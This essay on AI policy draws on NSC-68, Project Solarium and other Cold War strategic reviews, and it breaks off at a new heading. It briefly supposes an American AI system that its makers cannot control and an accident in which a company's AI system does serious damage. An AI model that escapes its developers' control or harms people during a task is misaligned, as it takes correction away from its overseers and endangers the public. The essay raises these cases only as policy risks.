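# Historical precedents for national strategy after a jump in AI capability

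## How a past strategic review becomes a guide for AI policy

A strategic reassessment is a formal government review of whether the country's whole strategy still fits its circumstances. It usually follows a trigger event, meaning a test, launch, release or discovery that makes existing plans look out of date. The best-known American cases are from the early Cold War, when officials rethought national strategy after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and again after it launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Policy analysts now treat such episodes as precedents for what a government should do after a capability shift, which is a change in AI systems' abilities large enough to alter what the government should plan for. Gibbons observed in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now everywhere in official speeches, policy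 debates and the press.

A typical example comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. In the preface to its report *Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP wrote that its strategy for 2025 to 2030 was "inspired by the purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68", the review that President Truman ordered after the Soviet atomic test. SCSP's president, Yll Bajraktari, confirmed at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that NSC-68 was the model.

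The precedent here is NSC-68, which was prompted by the end of the American nuclear monopoly. SCSP's preface names no single present-day counterpart to the Soviet test, only an era of fast technological change and geopolitical competition. Its claim about what carries over from NSC-68 to AI policy seems modest, because purpose, clarity and structure are features of a document, and a government could want a clear document whatever it thought of its rivals. But SCSP's recommendation also depends on what those rivals are like. According to a forum summary, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, SCSP compared three courses: retreat into isolation, continued half-hearted competition, or full use of American science and technology to become the unrivalled global power. It chose the last. That choice makes sense only if today's rivals resemble the Soviet bloc in the ways that mattered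 in 1950, and the fact that NSC-68 was well organised is no evidence that they do.

Other writers do name a trigger event. Mahmood (2026), in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, described AI systems that can find thousands of vulnerabilities in software that people had thought secure, and called their release a national security event.

### Who orders a reassessment

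In the US, a president can order a reassessment directly. The work then usually goes through the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials on security matters. Congress can also set up a commission by law. Private groups convene panels too, but these have no official standing, and the government may ignore their advice.

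Congress has used its power for AI at least once, to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and the security services. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and the commission's final report proposed a strategy in response. Deutch and Fedor (2026) credit such studies, including the 2024 report of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, with first exposing the mismatch between America's security posture and its new rivalries. In June 2026, a narrower proposal reached the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment that would have the Pentagon study and prepare for the security implications of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

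SCSP is an outside panel modeled on an earlier one. Bajraktari's *Written Statement* to a Senate forum on AI says that he and Eric Schmidt founded it in 2021, at Henry Kissinger's urging, to mirror the Special Studies Project that Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s. A newer panel produced the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), whose front pages list people from NVIDIA, AMD and Anthropic. Panels like these bring in technical knowledge that officials may lack, but also people whose employers sell the chips and models under discussion.

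The closest current equivalent to a presidential review is the Trump administration's "super intelligence" task force, which has 120 days to make recommendations to the president. It probably doesn't count as a strategic reassessment. Curi reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that, according to co-chair Scott Kupor, Trump has already told the task force not to hold up innovation, to keep America ahead, and to find a safe path forward. A group with those instructions can rethink the means, such as which agencies should regulate what, but it has much less room to ask whether staying ahead is the right goal.

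Two other kinds of government document are easy to confuse with a reassessment. One is the routine strategy document, which is issued because it is due. Since 1986 a statute has required the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year, though since George W. Bush presidents have in practice issued one per term. Lettow, in *U.S. National Security Strategy*, a 2021 study in the Texas National Security Review, compares most of those since the Cold War to extended speechwriting, with little systematic planning behind them. The other is the action plan. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, acknowledge that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers a wide range of short- and medium-term steps, but find that few people are working on a comprehensive national strategy for AI.

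The other precedent is the crash programme, a state-funded effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible, with cost a secondary concern. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, SCSP asks for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. SCSP has also urged Washington to carry out a reassessment, which is supposed to examine whether a goal is right, whereas a crash programme starts with the goal already settled.

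### How good strategies came about

Lettow's study is useful because it looks at how past administrations did this work. He ran strategic planning on the NSC staff from 2007 to 2009, and for the study he read historical records and interviewed eight former national security advisers and many other officials.

According to Lettow, the best strategies began with a close assessment of the rival. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, set the pattern in 1946 with a telegram that explained what Soviet leaders wanted, how they pursued it and what this meant for the United States. Lettow wants planners to ask Kennan's questions again, then compare their own country's strengths and weaknesses with the rival's. He prefers that they keep this work classified and decide afterwards what to publish.

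He also looks closely at who took part. Eisenhower's NSC generally met once a week, and in its first year it spent much of that time on strategy. Eisenhower told the members to give him their own advice, not to speak for their departments. Some members changed their minds. The treasury secretary, George Humphrey, at first wanted tight limits on security spending but gradually accepted the view that a fairly high but sustainable level was necessary. The council kept revising its strategy for the rest of Eisenhower's two terms.

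Less successful reviews are just as instructive. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, disliked formal planning. Walt Rostow at the State Department wrote a draft strategy of nearly 200 pages, largely on his own, but Kennedy never adopted it. A military officer who watched the discussions recorded that Bundy seemed to think such papers might be out of date before anyone finished them. Kupor told Curi in 2026 that AI legislation could similarly become obsolete at once. In 1989 George H. W. Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union before his appointees were in place. The Pentagon had no confirmed secretary for two months. Bush's adviser, Brent Scowcroft, found the resulting papers unimaginative and asked Condoleezza Rice to redo the Soviet one. Even so, Lettow thinks the exercise was useful because arguing over the studies got senior officials used to working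 out policy together.

The study draws these lessons from a set of histories and does not test them. Lettow admires Eisenhower and the elder Bush, and many things besides planning shaped how the Cold War went. He concedes that Eisenhower quite possibly ended up with the strategy he had in mind from the start. Kennedy got through the Cuban missile crisis without a written strategy, though Lettow thinks some of Kennedy's crises came close to ending badly. The evidence therefore better supports the limited conclusion that a good review makes senior officials test their assumptions and commit to a common strategy than the idea that it finds the right one.

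Eisenhower's procedure is also harder to apply to AI, because a council of cabinet secretaries could follow it and still leave out the people who make key decisions about the technology. The planners Lettow praises were studying a rival state, and the people who would carry out the strategy all worked for the president. With AI, private companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, and Gibbons stresses that their chief executives personally make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people.

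### Five things that analysts borrow

Analysts who cite a past review may be borrowing its alarm, its method, its strategy, the institutions that followed it, or the restraint that governments eventually learned. Each kind of borrowing needs different evidence.

Borrowing the alarm means arguing that an event should jolt the government as the Soviet test did. Mahmood's argument about new models and the AI commission's warning are both examples. Such an argument holds only if the event revealed something existing plans did not allow for. The constant risk is threat inflation, which means overstating a rival's strength or intentions, by mistake or to win support for a policy.

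Borrowing the method requires assuming much less. *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025) proposes that governments adapt Eisenhower's 1953 exercise, in which separate teams each presented the president with a different strategy, to what it calls today's generational challenges. The proposal could be sensible even if AI does not resemble the Soviet Union. It depends only on whether the procedure improves decisions and whether today's leaders would give it as much time as Eisenhower did.

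NSC-68 called for a military build-up and worldwide containment, and anyone who wants an equivalent strategy for AI has to show that the rivalry with China resembles the one with the Soviet Union. Critics mostly dispute this resemblance. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that Washington assumes a decisive race with Beijing, like the races for the atomic bomb and space, and so risks refighting the Cold War in a different kind of contest.

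Some AI policy proposals are based on existing institutions. The most familiar is an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Those inspections work because nuclear programmes leave traces that inspectors can check, so the case for an AI agency depends on whether AI development leaves comparable ones.

People who take restraint as the lesson of this history look to the treaties that came later. Gibbons notes the interest in what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could teach AI governance. That treaty dates from 1968, more than twenty years after Hiroshima, and several dangerous crises occurred in between. People who cite it for AI generally hope to reach similar restraint without first going through such a period, but the precedent gives no particular reason to expect that.

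### Listing likenesses and differences

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, is the standard guide to using historical comparisons well. It grew out of a course they taught together at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to an essay in The Good Men Project. Before making any comparison, decision makers sort their beliefs about the present situation into three columns: what they know, what is unclear, and what they presume. Then, for each past case that comes to mind, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. The columns are meant to catch presumptions that have been mistaken for facts, often ones carried over from the past case itself.

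Their example of how things go wrong is the swine flu scare of 1976. That February an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories identified a swine-type virus that experts linked to the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and in December the government suspended the programme after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder.

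The 1976 outbreak did resemble the 1918 pandemic. The virus seemed to be of the same family, it passed from person to person, it had killed a healthy young man, and most people under fifty had no immunity. But the differences were large. The 1918 pandemic killed more than half a million Americans, many of them through bacterial pneumonia for which doctors had no antibiotics, and it spread through the crowded camps and troopships of a world war. In 1976 doctors had antibiotics, one person died, and nobody found the virus circulating beyond the base.

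Sorting officials' beliefs into what was known, unclear and presumed leads to a similar conclusion. Officials knew that the virus had infected recruits at Fort Dix. It was unclear whether it would spread further and how severe it would be. They presumed that it would return the next winter with something like the force of 1918, and the whole programme rested on that presumption. According to Shortform's *Thinking in Time Summary*, the book concludes that the fixation on 1918 led officials to neglect crucial differences.

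The two lists support an intermediate course, in which Ford would have had the vaccine manufactured and stored, with injections beginning only if the virus turned up elsewhere. Russell Alexander, a public-health professor on the advisory committee, asked at the time what evidence would justify stockpiling instead of vaccinating. Neustadt and May turned his question into a general test, which asks what new facts, arriving by when, would change a decision-maker's mind.

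### Why decision makers choose poor analogies

Neustadt and May assume that officials can learn to handle comparisons better. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, is less hopeful. He argues that analogies help shape decisions, while sceptics hold that leaders decide on other grounds, such as power or domestic politics, and look for a historical parallel afterwards to win support for the decision. In Khong's account, leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake and what to do. They also use them to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

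His evidence is the American decision to go to war in Vietnam in 1965, which he studied through interviews and newly declassified documents. Three comparisons dominated. The lesson of Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, was that appeasement leads to a bigger war. Korea gave reason to think that the United States could save a southern state from a communist northern one, and also that China might enter the war if the Americans pushed too hard. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 was a warning that a Western army could lose there.

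The Munich analogy can explain why Lyndon Johnson's advisers wanted to fight in Vietnam, but it fits almost any forceful option. The Korean analogy explains the form the war took. Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the heaviest bombing plans, choosing gradual bombing and then a staged deployment of ground troops. One would expect this from people who thought the Korean War had been worth fighting and who remembered Chinese armies crossing the Yalu River in 1950. Much of the analogies' influence therefore came from ruling options out.

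Officials drew the same comparisons in private, where they had no public to win over, which is good evidence against the strong sceptical view. It is not conclusive, because they still had colleagues to persuade, and an adviser who already favoured a limited war would have found Korea a convenient case to cite.

Carefully listing how a precedent differs from the present case may not change policymakers' minds. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memorandum on how Vietnam differed from Korea. South Korea had had a stable government, the United Nations had authorised the war, many countries had sent troops, and the war had begun with an open invasion across a border. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball thought France's war in Indochina was a better comparison, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

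Khong's explanation in *Analogies at War*, drawn from cognitive psychology, is that people pick a past case for its surface similarities, then hold on to it and ignore the evidence against it. They also favour cases they remember vividly. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had handled East Asia at the State Department when the Korean War broke out, while Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French. If Khong is right, it is no surprise that an American security establishment shaped by the Cold War would turn to it for analogies when AI advances. The ease with which NSC-68 or the Manhattan Project comes to mind would then be no evidence that either fits.

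Four questions follow for any precedent that someone offers as a guide to AI policy.

1. What set off the review? A sudden event, a slow build-up of worry and a change of president are different starting points, and a proposal for AI should be able to name its own.
2. What did the review change? Some reviews redirected budgets and forces. Others recorded what officials already intended, or had little effect until a later shock.
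3. What do its advocates say transfers to AI: the alarm, the method, the content, the institutions or the restraint?
4. What does not transfer? A difference that weakens or defeats a transfer claim is a disanalogy. Here Alexander's question is worth asking again, because advocates who cannot say what difference would change their minds are probably using the precedent as Johnson's advisers used Korea.

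## The 1950 review after the Soviet atomic bomb: NSC-68

NSC-68 is a report of about seventy pages that State and Defense Department officials wrote for President Truman in early 1950. It called for the United States to rearm, and to help its allies rearm, fast enough to contain the Soviet Union everywhere. Truman held back until war broke out in Korea that June. He then approved the report, and defence appropriations more than tripled from one fiscal year to the next. Many people now regard NSC-68 as the founding document of American Cold War strategy, so people who want something similar for AI are drawn to it.

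### The Soviet test and Truman's order

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Americans learned of it in September, and air samples confirmed it. According to the Air Force historian Herman Wolk's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), American experts had not expected a Soviet bomb before 1952. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had blown up by accident. Truman accepted the evidence and announced the test on 23 September. In October Mao Zedong's Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China.

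Neither event changed the budget at first. Truman still wanted to hold down defence spending and reduce the country's war debt. Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, thought the country needed 70 air groups, but it was paying for 48. After the test he warned that the United States was "no longer secure" and pressed for a faster build-up. He did not get the money for more groups, and he left the post in April 1950.

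The formal review grew out of the decision on whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Truman had put that question to Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The three men saw that a decision to test the weapon might settle later questions by default, because a successful test would increase the pressure to stockpile it, and the government would then have to decide when to use it. They recommended a review of the country's whole strategy. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the bomb's feasibility to continue and called for "a reexamination of our objectives in peace and war" in a directive reprinted in Drew's *NSC-68* (1994).

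This may be the episode's closest parallel to present decisions about AI, because a government that funds a more capable system will also come under pressure to use it. Yet SCSP's account of NSC-68's origins omits the hydrogen bomb.

### Two months of drafting

Truman made Acheson and Johnson jointly responsible for the review. The National Security Council had almost no staff of its own, so the work went to Paul Nitze, who had just succeeded George Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Nitze's group of State and Defense officials first met on 8 February and circulated a draft by the 23rd.

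According to the *NSC-68* chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he began the review convinced from his study of the Pacific war that American weakness had provoked the attack on Pearl Harbor. He invited outside consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but they did not change his mind. They raised versions of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for defence can look as if it is preparing to attack, and its rival may arm in response.

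Johnson was the main obstacle. He had promised Truman that he would keep the military budget to $13 billion, and he saw the review as a plot to break that ceiling. He ordered that all contact between the State Department and the armed services go through his office. In a 1993 lecture that Drew reprints, Nitze recalled that senior officers had come to accept the ceiling themselves. They asked for a few more air groups, divisions and ships, and could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion.

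The agencies' agreement owed a good deal to Nitze outmanoeuvring Johnson. Nitze had already been working with the services to isolate Johnson when he tried to brief Johnson and Acheson on 22 March. Johnson said he had learned of the draft only that morning, refused to hear its conclusions and stormed out. After Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the report, Johnson signed it too, and it reached Truman on 7 April.

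### How the report makes its case

NSC-68 first argued that a "new fanatic faith" drove the Soviet Union, which wanted to bring the whole world under its authority. It described the conflict as one between freedom and slavery, and the United States as the main enemy that Moscow had to subvert or destroy. If Soviet aims had no limit, a Soviet gain anywhere was a step towards the next, and the United States had to resist all of them, whereas Kennan had wanted to concentrate on five centres of power.

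The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. NSC-68 projected that by 1954 the Soviets would also have enough aircraft to do extensive damage to the United States.

That threshold mattered because the United States had too few soldiers in Western Europe to stop an invasion and relied on the threat of atomic retaliation instead. Once the Soviet Union could respond in kind, an American president might not dare to carry out the threat. Moscow could then advance in small steps, and each time the United States would have to choose between total war and doing nothing. Nitze's group concluded that the West needed more conventional forces before the Soviet Union reached the threshold. They also feared that two large atomic arsenals might tempt one side to strike first.

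Nitze later insisted that nobody had forecast a war in 1954. The claim was that danger would rise sharply by then if the United States kept to its existing programmes. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* states in its conclusions that the threat was of the same character as the one officials had described in 1948, but more immediate.

NSC-68 then compares four courses of action. It rejects continuing existing policies because the balance would worsen, isolation because it would abandon the allies, and also starting a war. The fourth, which it calls "the remaining course of action", is a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. Nitze thought talks with Moscow would be fruitless while the United States looked weak, so negotiation would have to wait until the build-up was well under way.

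NSC-68's argument by elimination is weakened by the options it left out. It did not list a moderate increase in spending or better use of the existing budget, though some officials at the time favoured something of that kind.

The report also contains no cost estimate, and Nitze gave two explanations for the omission. At a seminar with Acheson in 1953, soon after they left office, he put the necessary effort at about $50 billion a year and said the drafters would never have won the other agencies' agreement with such a figure in the paper. In 1993 he said that Acheson had wanted the government to settle its policy first and deal with implementation separately. The 1953 explanation is probably nearer the truth, because it is more damaging and was given closer to the events.

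NSC-68 was written partly to persuade. Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state, advised the drafters to write in "Hemingway sentences". Nitze said at the time that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching", although in 1993 he said they had written for top policymakers and left the public for later. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision it could carry out. SCSP quotes that line in its own preface without expressing unease.

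### Dissent inside the government

Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the State Department's leading Soviet specialists, thought the draft exaggerated how much Soviet leaders wanted to expand. Bohlen thought the leaders wanted above all to keep power at home, then to hold on to their satellites, and only after that to spread communism further. Nitze changed the wording to address their objections, but by his own account he never satisfied them.

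The intelligence agencies also disagreed about what the Soviet bomb meant. On 10 February 1950 the CIA sent the other agencies a draft on how the bomb affected the probability of war. Their comments showed that no early agreement was possible.

Some of the military estimates were badly wrong. The CIA credited the Soviet army with 175 combat-capable divisions. Analysts later found that a third were at full strength, a third were at half strength and the rest were skeleton units, the equivalent of fewer than ninety full divisions. This was threat inflation, though Nitze presented it as an honest error by the people who supplied the figures.

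In *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, Thompson raised a more basic objection, which holds whatever Stalin's intentions were. He agreed with most of the analysis but told Acheson that the conclusions did not follow from it. The draft recommended sharp increases in military spending and aid without examining existing programmes or showing where they fell short. Thompson suspected that a proper survey would show a need for better allocation of resources rather than a very large increase, and he wanted a top-level board to look into it.

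Critics also object that the report turned containment into a mainly military policy. Kennan's version had relied more on economic aid and political pressure than on armed force. Nitze replied that the aims had not changed since Kennan's own 1948 strategy, NSC 20/4, but admitted changing the scale of the effort and the emphasis on American military strength. Those are large changes, and NSC 20/4 had listed excessive arms spending among the things that could weaken the country. The best defence of Nitze is the argument about Europe, because the threat of atomic retaliation was losing credibility and would have done so even if Bohlen was right about Soviet priorities.

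North Korea's Soviet-backed invasion of the South on 25 June 1950 seemed to settle the dispute in Nitze's favour, but it fits Kennan and Bohlen's view almost as well. In February, Nitze had named the Korean peninsula as one of the places where Moscow might test American resolve. Kennan and Bohlen believed, according to a paper in *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998), that Stalin did not want war but would expand wherever he found a soft spot. South Korea was such a spot in early 1950, since Acheson had publicly placed it outside America's defensive perimeter.

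The same contributor traces Acheson and Nitze's view to the Munich analogy, in which Stalin was another Hitler. If so, anyone who uses NSC-68 as a precedent for AI is relying on a report that itself relied on a doubtful precedent. However, the dissenters did not oppose rearming. In a later memorandum, *The Bases of Soviet Action*, Bohlen accepted that a heavily armed totalitarian state gave the West a solid reason to rearm.

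### Korea and the money

On 12 April Truman sent the report to the National Security Council without approving it and asked which programmes it implied and what they would cost, adding that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". The Budget Bureau thought the report exaggerated the threat and oversimplified the military remedies. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, suggests that Truman also wanted to delay a decision, because rejecting the report outright would have exposed him to the charge of being soft on communism.

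Spending began to rise that spring, but not by much. Johnson asked Congress for another $300 million for aircraft, and a Senate subcommittee proposed raising the $13 billion defence budget to $15.6 billion. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June, Truman sent troops and asked for $10 billion more, plus $4 billion in military aid, most of it for NATO countries. He approved NSC-68's conclusions on 30 September. After Chinese forces drove the Americans back from the Yalu River in November, the Joint Chiefs wanted the build-up finished two years sooner. Truman asked for a further $16.8 billion, approved a revised programme on 14 December and declared a national emergency two days later.

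Historians give different totals, partly because they count different things. The American fiscal year 1951 began on 1 July 1950, days after the invasion.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 billion | Defence appropriations, fiscal 1950 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| $13 billion | Truman's proposed defence spending, fiscal 1951 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| $47.3 billion | Defence appropriations, fiscal 1951 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
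| $48.2 billion | Defence budget Truman endorsed, fiscal 1951 | Drew |
| $58 billion | Defence spending, fiscal 1951 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| $59.9 billion | Defence appropriations, fiscal 1952 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

The $58 billion figure for 1951 is the outlier and probably covers more than the other two. Lindsay also writes that the jump exceeded anything Nitze's team had imagined, which is hard to reconcile with Nitze's statement that they had $50 billion in mind.

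Acheson said "Korea saved us". Wolk thinks that without the war Truman would have supported some increase in defense spending, but a much smaller one. The figures support that guess. In the roughly ten weeks between the report's delivery and the invasion, Congress was discussing an increase of about $2.6 billion, and within the year the increase was above $30 billion.

NSC-68 affected how the government spent the money made available by the Korean War. That money funded a build-up that Nitze had designed mainly for Europe, including more American troops there and a NATO command under General Eisenhower. If the report had not already made the case for this build-up, Truman might have spent far more of the money on Korea alone.

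Even so, Nitze complained near the end of Truman's presidency that American security programmes had never matched the objectives in NSC-68 and similar papers. Pentagon officials had told him repeatedly that the defence programme was not designed to produce the strength those papers described. Eisenhower then cut defence spending and revised the strategy.

### Who invokes NSC-68 now

SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness*, published in May 2024, acknowledges in its preface that it borrows NSC-68's purpose, clarity and structure, but it also borrows headings and wording. SCSP's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and president, Ylli Bajraktari, describe it as written in the style of a secret paper that Henry Kissinger declassified 25 years later. Several headings come almost unchanged from the 1950 text, including "The Fundamental Purpose of the United States" and "Background of the Present World Crisis".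 Nitze's group wrote a chapter on the "fundamental design" of the Kremlin, and SCSP's paper has an annex on the fundamental designs of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang. Both documents describe "two complex sets of factors" that have changed the distribution of power, and both warn that the fate of civilisation is at stake.

Like NSC-68, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argues by elimination. According to *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, it rejects drift because America's rivals would wear down the world order, and isolation because it would invite war and slow innovation. It omits only NSC-68's option of starting a war. SCSP replaces NSC-68's date of 1954 with a window from 2025 to 2030, and rearmament with large technology programmes. When it announced the report, SCSP named AGI first among six technologies that deserve a national "moonshot".

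SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which made a related argument in its final report. One chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, urges the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Nitze's group wanted something similar from Truman, but centred on an army rather than a technology race.

The urgency of NSC-68 also appears in two 2026 publications on AI. Mahmood wants a single national security strategy for AI, and points out that AI companies now keep their best models from the public because they are so good at cyberattacks. In the Atlantic Council (2026) report, a commission treats Anthropic's Mythos model as a fundamental change in global security and warns that time to act is running out.

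Another admirer of NSC-68, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, applies it to China and Russia in The Vandenberg Coalition's *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War* (2026), which does not mention AI. He wants a frank assessment of the adversary and a budget that matches the strategy. He also describes an increase to as much as $50 billion as NSC-68's central recommendation, although its drafters left that figure out. Nitze's group got their strategy endorsed by keeping it separate from the budget, so they deliberately avoided matching the two as Montgomery recommends.

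O'Dowd (2021), in the US Army monograph *Applying Critical Elements of NSC-68 to Contemporary United States Security Strategies*, also starts from China's rise. He compares the 200 atomic bombs that Nitze expected the Soviet Union to have in 1954 with a Pentagon forecast that China would have 200 missiles able to reach the United States by 2025. But the Soviet figure meant the end of the near-safety from atomic attack that the United States still had in 1950, whereas by 2021 the country had lived without that safety for decades.

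### One rival, one document and a deadline

O'Dowd wants American strategy to concentrate on a single adversary, as NSC-68 did, so that threats do not compete for resources. SCSP groups four countries as an "Axis of Disruptors", while admitting that their actions may not yet be coordinated. The 1950 review shows the risk of treating separate countries as one adversary. NSC-68 described an international communist movement under the Kremlin's control, but within little more than a decade China and the Soviet Union were open enemies.

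With AI, a single rival is harder to identify, even within China. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* describes a competitive commercial market in which Zhipu AI earns most of its revenue from services to businesses, MiniMax gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from international sales, and Alibaba gave away its Qwen model to bring customers to its cloud. The article argues that treating these companies as one centrally planned threat produces policies that are too blunt or too narrow. A defender of SCSP could answer that Beijing can direct private companies when it chooses to, and that commercial models have military uses. That is a reason to watch what the Chinese state does with the technology, but it doesn't show that the state planned the industry. An American system that its makers cannot control would also be dangerous, even if China had no AI industry. SCSP recommends spending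 on such risks, but says that they should not dominate discussion of AGI.

The United States has already tried to align its agencies on AI with one document. In October 2024 Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, announced a presidential memorandum that he called the country's first strategy for AI and national security. Thirteen months later Mazarr and Agachi still found little work under way on a comprehensive national strategy. Nitze's paper, NSC-68, also left the Pentagon working to different goals, even with a president's signature and a war to support its case. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs complained that neither NSC-68 nor its predecessor stated what the United States would be trying to achieve in a global war. Nitze's staff drafted an answer, but Acheson stopped the work for fear that it would leak. A strategy paper can win agreement by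 leaving out the questions on which its readers would disagree, but those questions arise again later.

The deadline is the most useful part of NSC-68 to borrow, provided that the new deadline is justified in the same way. Nitze's group named a capability, estimated when the Soviet Union would have it and explained which option the United States would then lose. A reader could challenge any of those steps. SCSP bases its window for action on the expectation that other nations will try to reach AGI first, but says that the precise meaning of AGI is still changing. A comparable case for AI would have to say which ability matters, such as finding and exploiting flaws in power-grid software without human help, and what the United States could no longer do once a rival had it. Without those details, people could use the phrase "before it is too late" to justify almost any programme.

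Deadlines also discourage talks. Nitze wanted negotiations to wait until the West was stronger, which made some sense when the danger was a Soviet attack. If part of the danger from AI is shared, because a badly controlled system could harm the country that built it and its rivals, waiting to negotiate is riskier. SCSP goes further than Nitze by calling the constant examination of escalation risks counterproductive.

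Threat inflation is as much a worry now as it was in 1950. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that companies with a stake in the race have won large defence contracts, including Palantir (up to $10 billion) and Scale ($249 million). It adds that Biden's restrictions on chips for China were based partly on a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Like NSC-68's claim that the Soviet Union was driven by a "fanatic faith", this belief makes every small loss look permanent. Symington had an interest in stressing the Soviet threat because he wanted more aircraft, but the Soviet bomb was still dangerous. Likewise, the companies' commercial motive does not prove that the belief about AGI is wrong.

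SCSP's treatment of China has another problem. It lists the country's falling population, property crisis and slow growth, then suggests these troubles could make Beijing more aggressive. If strength and weakness both raise the threat, it is hard to see what news could lower it. Russell Alexander asked what evidence would change the plan for the swine flu programme, and the same question has no obvious answer here.

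CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* proposes restraint as an alternative to a militarised strategy. It argues that AI will transform economic power in particular, and that this favours trade and diplomacy over military force. Kennan would probably have recognised the argument. It is less convincing for cyber-attack, where AI's military uses are already plain, than for most of what companies and governments do with the technology.

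### What an AI counterpart of Korea would be

Truman ordered the review in response to the Soviet atomic bomb, but he agreed to fund its recommendations only after North Korea invaded South Korea. The invasion persuaded him because it was an act of aggression, whereas the bomb was only a capability. Everyone could see who had crossed the border, American troops were soon fighting, and NSC-68 had already explained what such an attack meant.

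No AI model release has had all of these features. Mythos is the obvious candidate for a trigger event, but it came from an American company. It showed Washington both a new danger and an American lead, whereas the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American atomic monopoly. Officials in Beijing may have more reason than officials in Washington to compare Mythos to the 1949 test.

A closer counterpart to North Korea's invasion of the South would be a foreign state using AI to shut down American hospitals or power stations. But the attacker might be hard to identify, unlike the North Korean soldiers who crossed the 38th parallel. Investigators might need weeks to trace a cyber-attack while pressure to retaliate grew. The attacker might also be a terrorist group or criminal gang using a model it had stolen or downloaded.

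The shock could just as well be an accident in which an American company's AI system did serious damage. A strategy modelled on NSC-68 would then be a poor guide, because the remedy would be to change how the government supervises American companies, and a race with China could make it harder to slow them down. Officials in a crisis tend to use the analysis they already have. In June 1950 that analysis was about Soviet expansion, so they interpreted the invasion of South Korea as part of it. If the only AI strategy they have is about beating China, an accident could lead them to spend more on the race.

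## Project Solarium and other reviews copied for their method

Project Solarium was a secret exercise in the summer of 1953 in which three teams each developed a different Cold War strategy and presented it to President Eisenhower. It was named after the White House sunroom where he and his advisers agreed on the idea. That October, his administration adopted a new national strategy, NSC 162/2, which replaced Truman's strategy based on NSC-68. People who cite Solarium mostly want to repeat its procedure with new teams and a new question, while analysts who cite NSC-68 tend to want its urgency or structure.

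### The argument in the sunroom

Eisenhower inherited a strategy he thought the country could not afford. Defence had cost $45 billion in 1952, or 68 per cent of federal spending. But during the election campaign Republicans had promised a bolder policy, attacking containment as defeatist and talking of liberating countries under communist rule. Much of that language came from John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state.

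Eisenhower and Dulles discussed how to deal with the Soviet Union on 8 May 1953. *Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023) suggests that the conversation may have amounted to a debate. Dulles said that time was working against the United States. He wanted to draw a line that the Soviets could not cross without risking general war, and also to push communism back from places it already held. Eisenhower disagreed that time was against the United States, and he still saw merit in containment as George Kennan had first conceived it, before NSC-68 made it much more military and expensive. He could have overruled Dulles on the spot, but he had teams develop the alternatives and argue for them in front of him.

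This review came from a change of president and a disagreement between the new president and his most important minister, not from a foreign shock. That makes it a better precedent for a government with doubts about its strategy than for one reacting to a sudden event.

### Three teams at the War College

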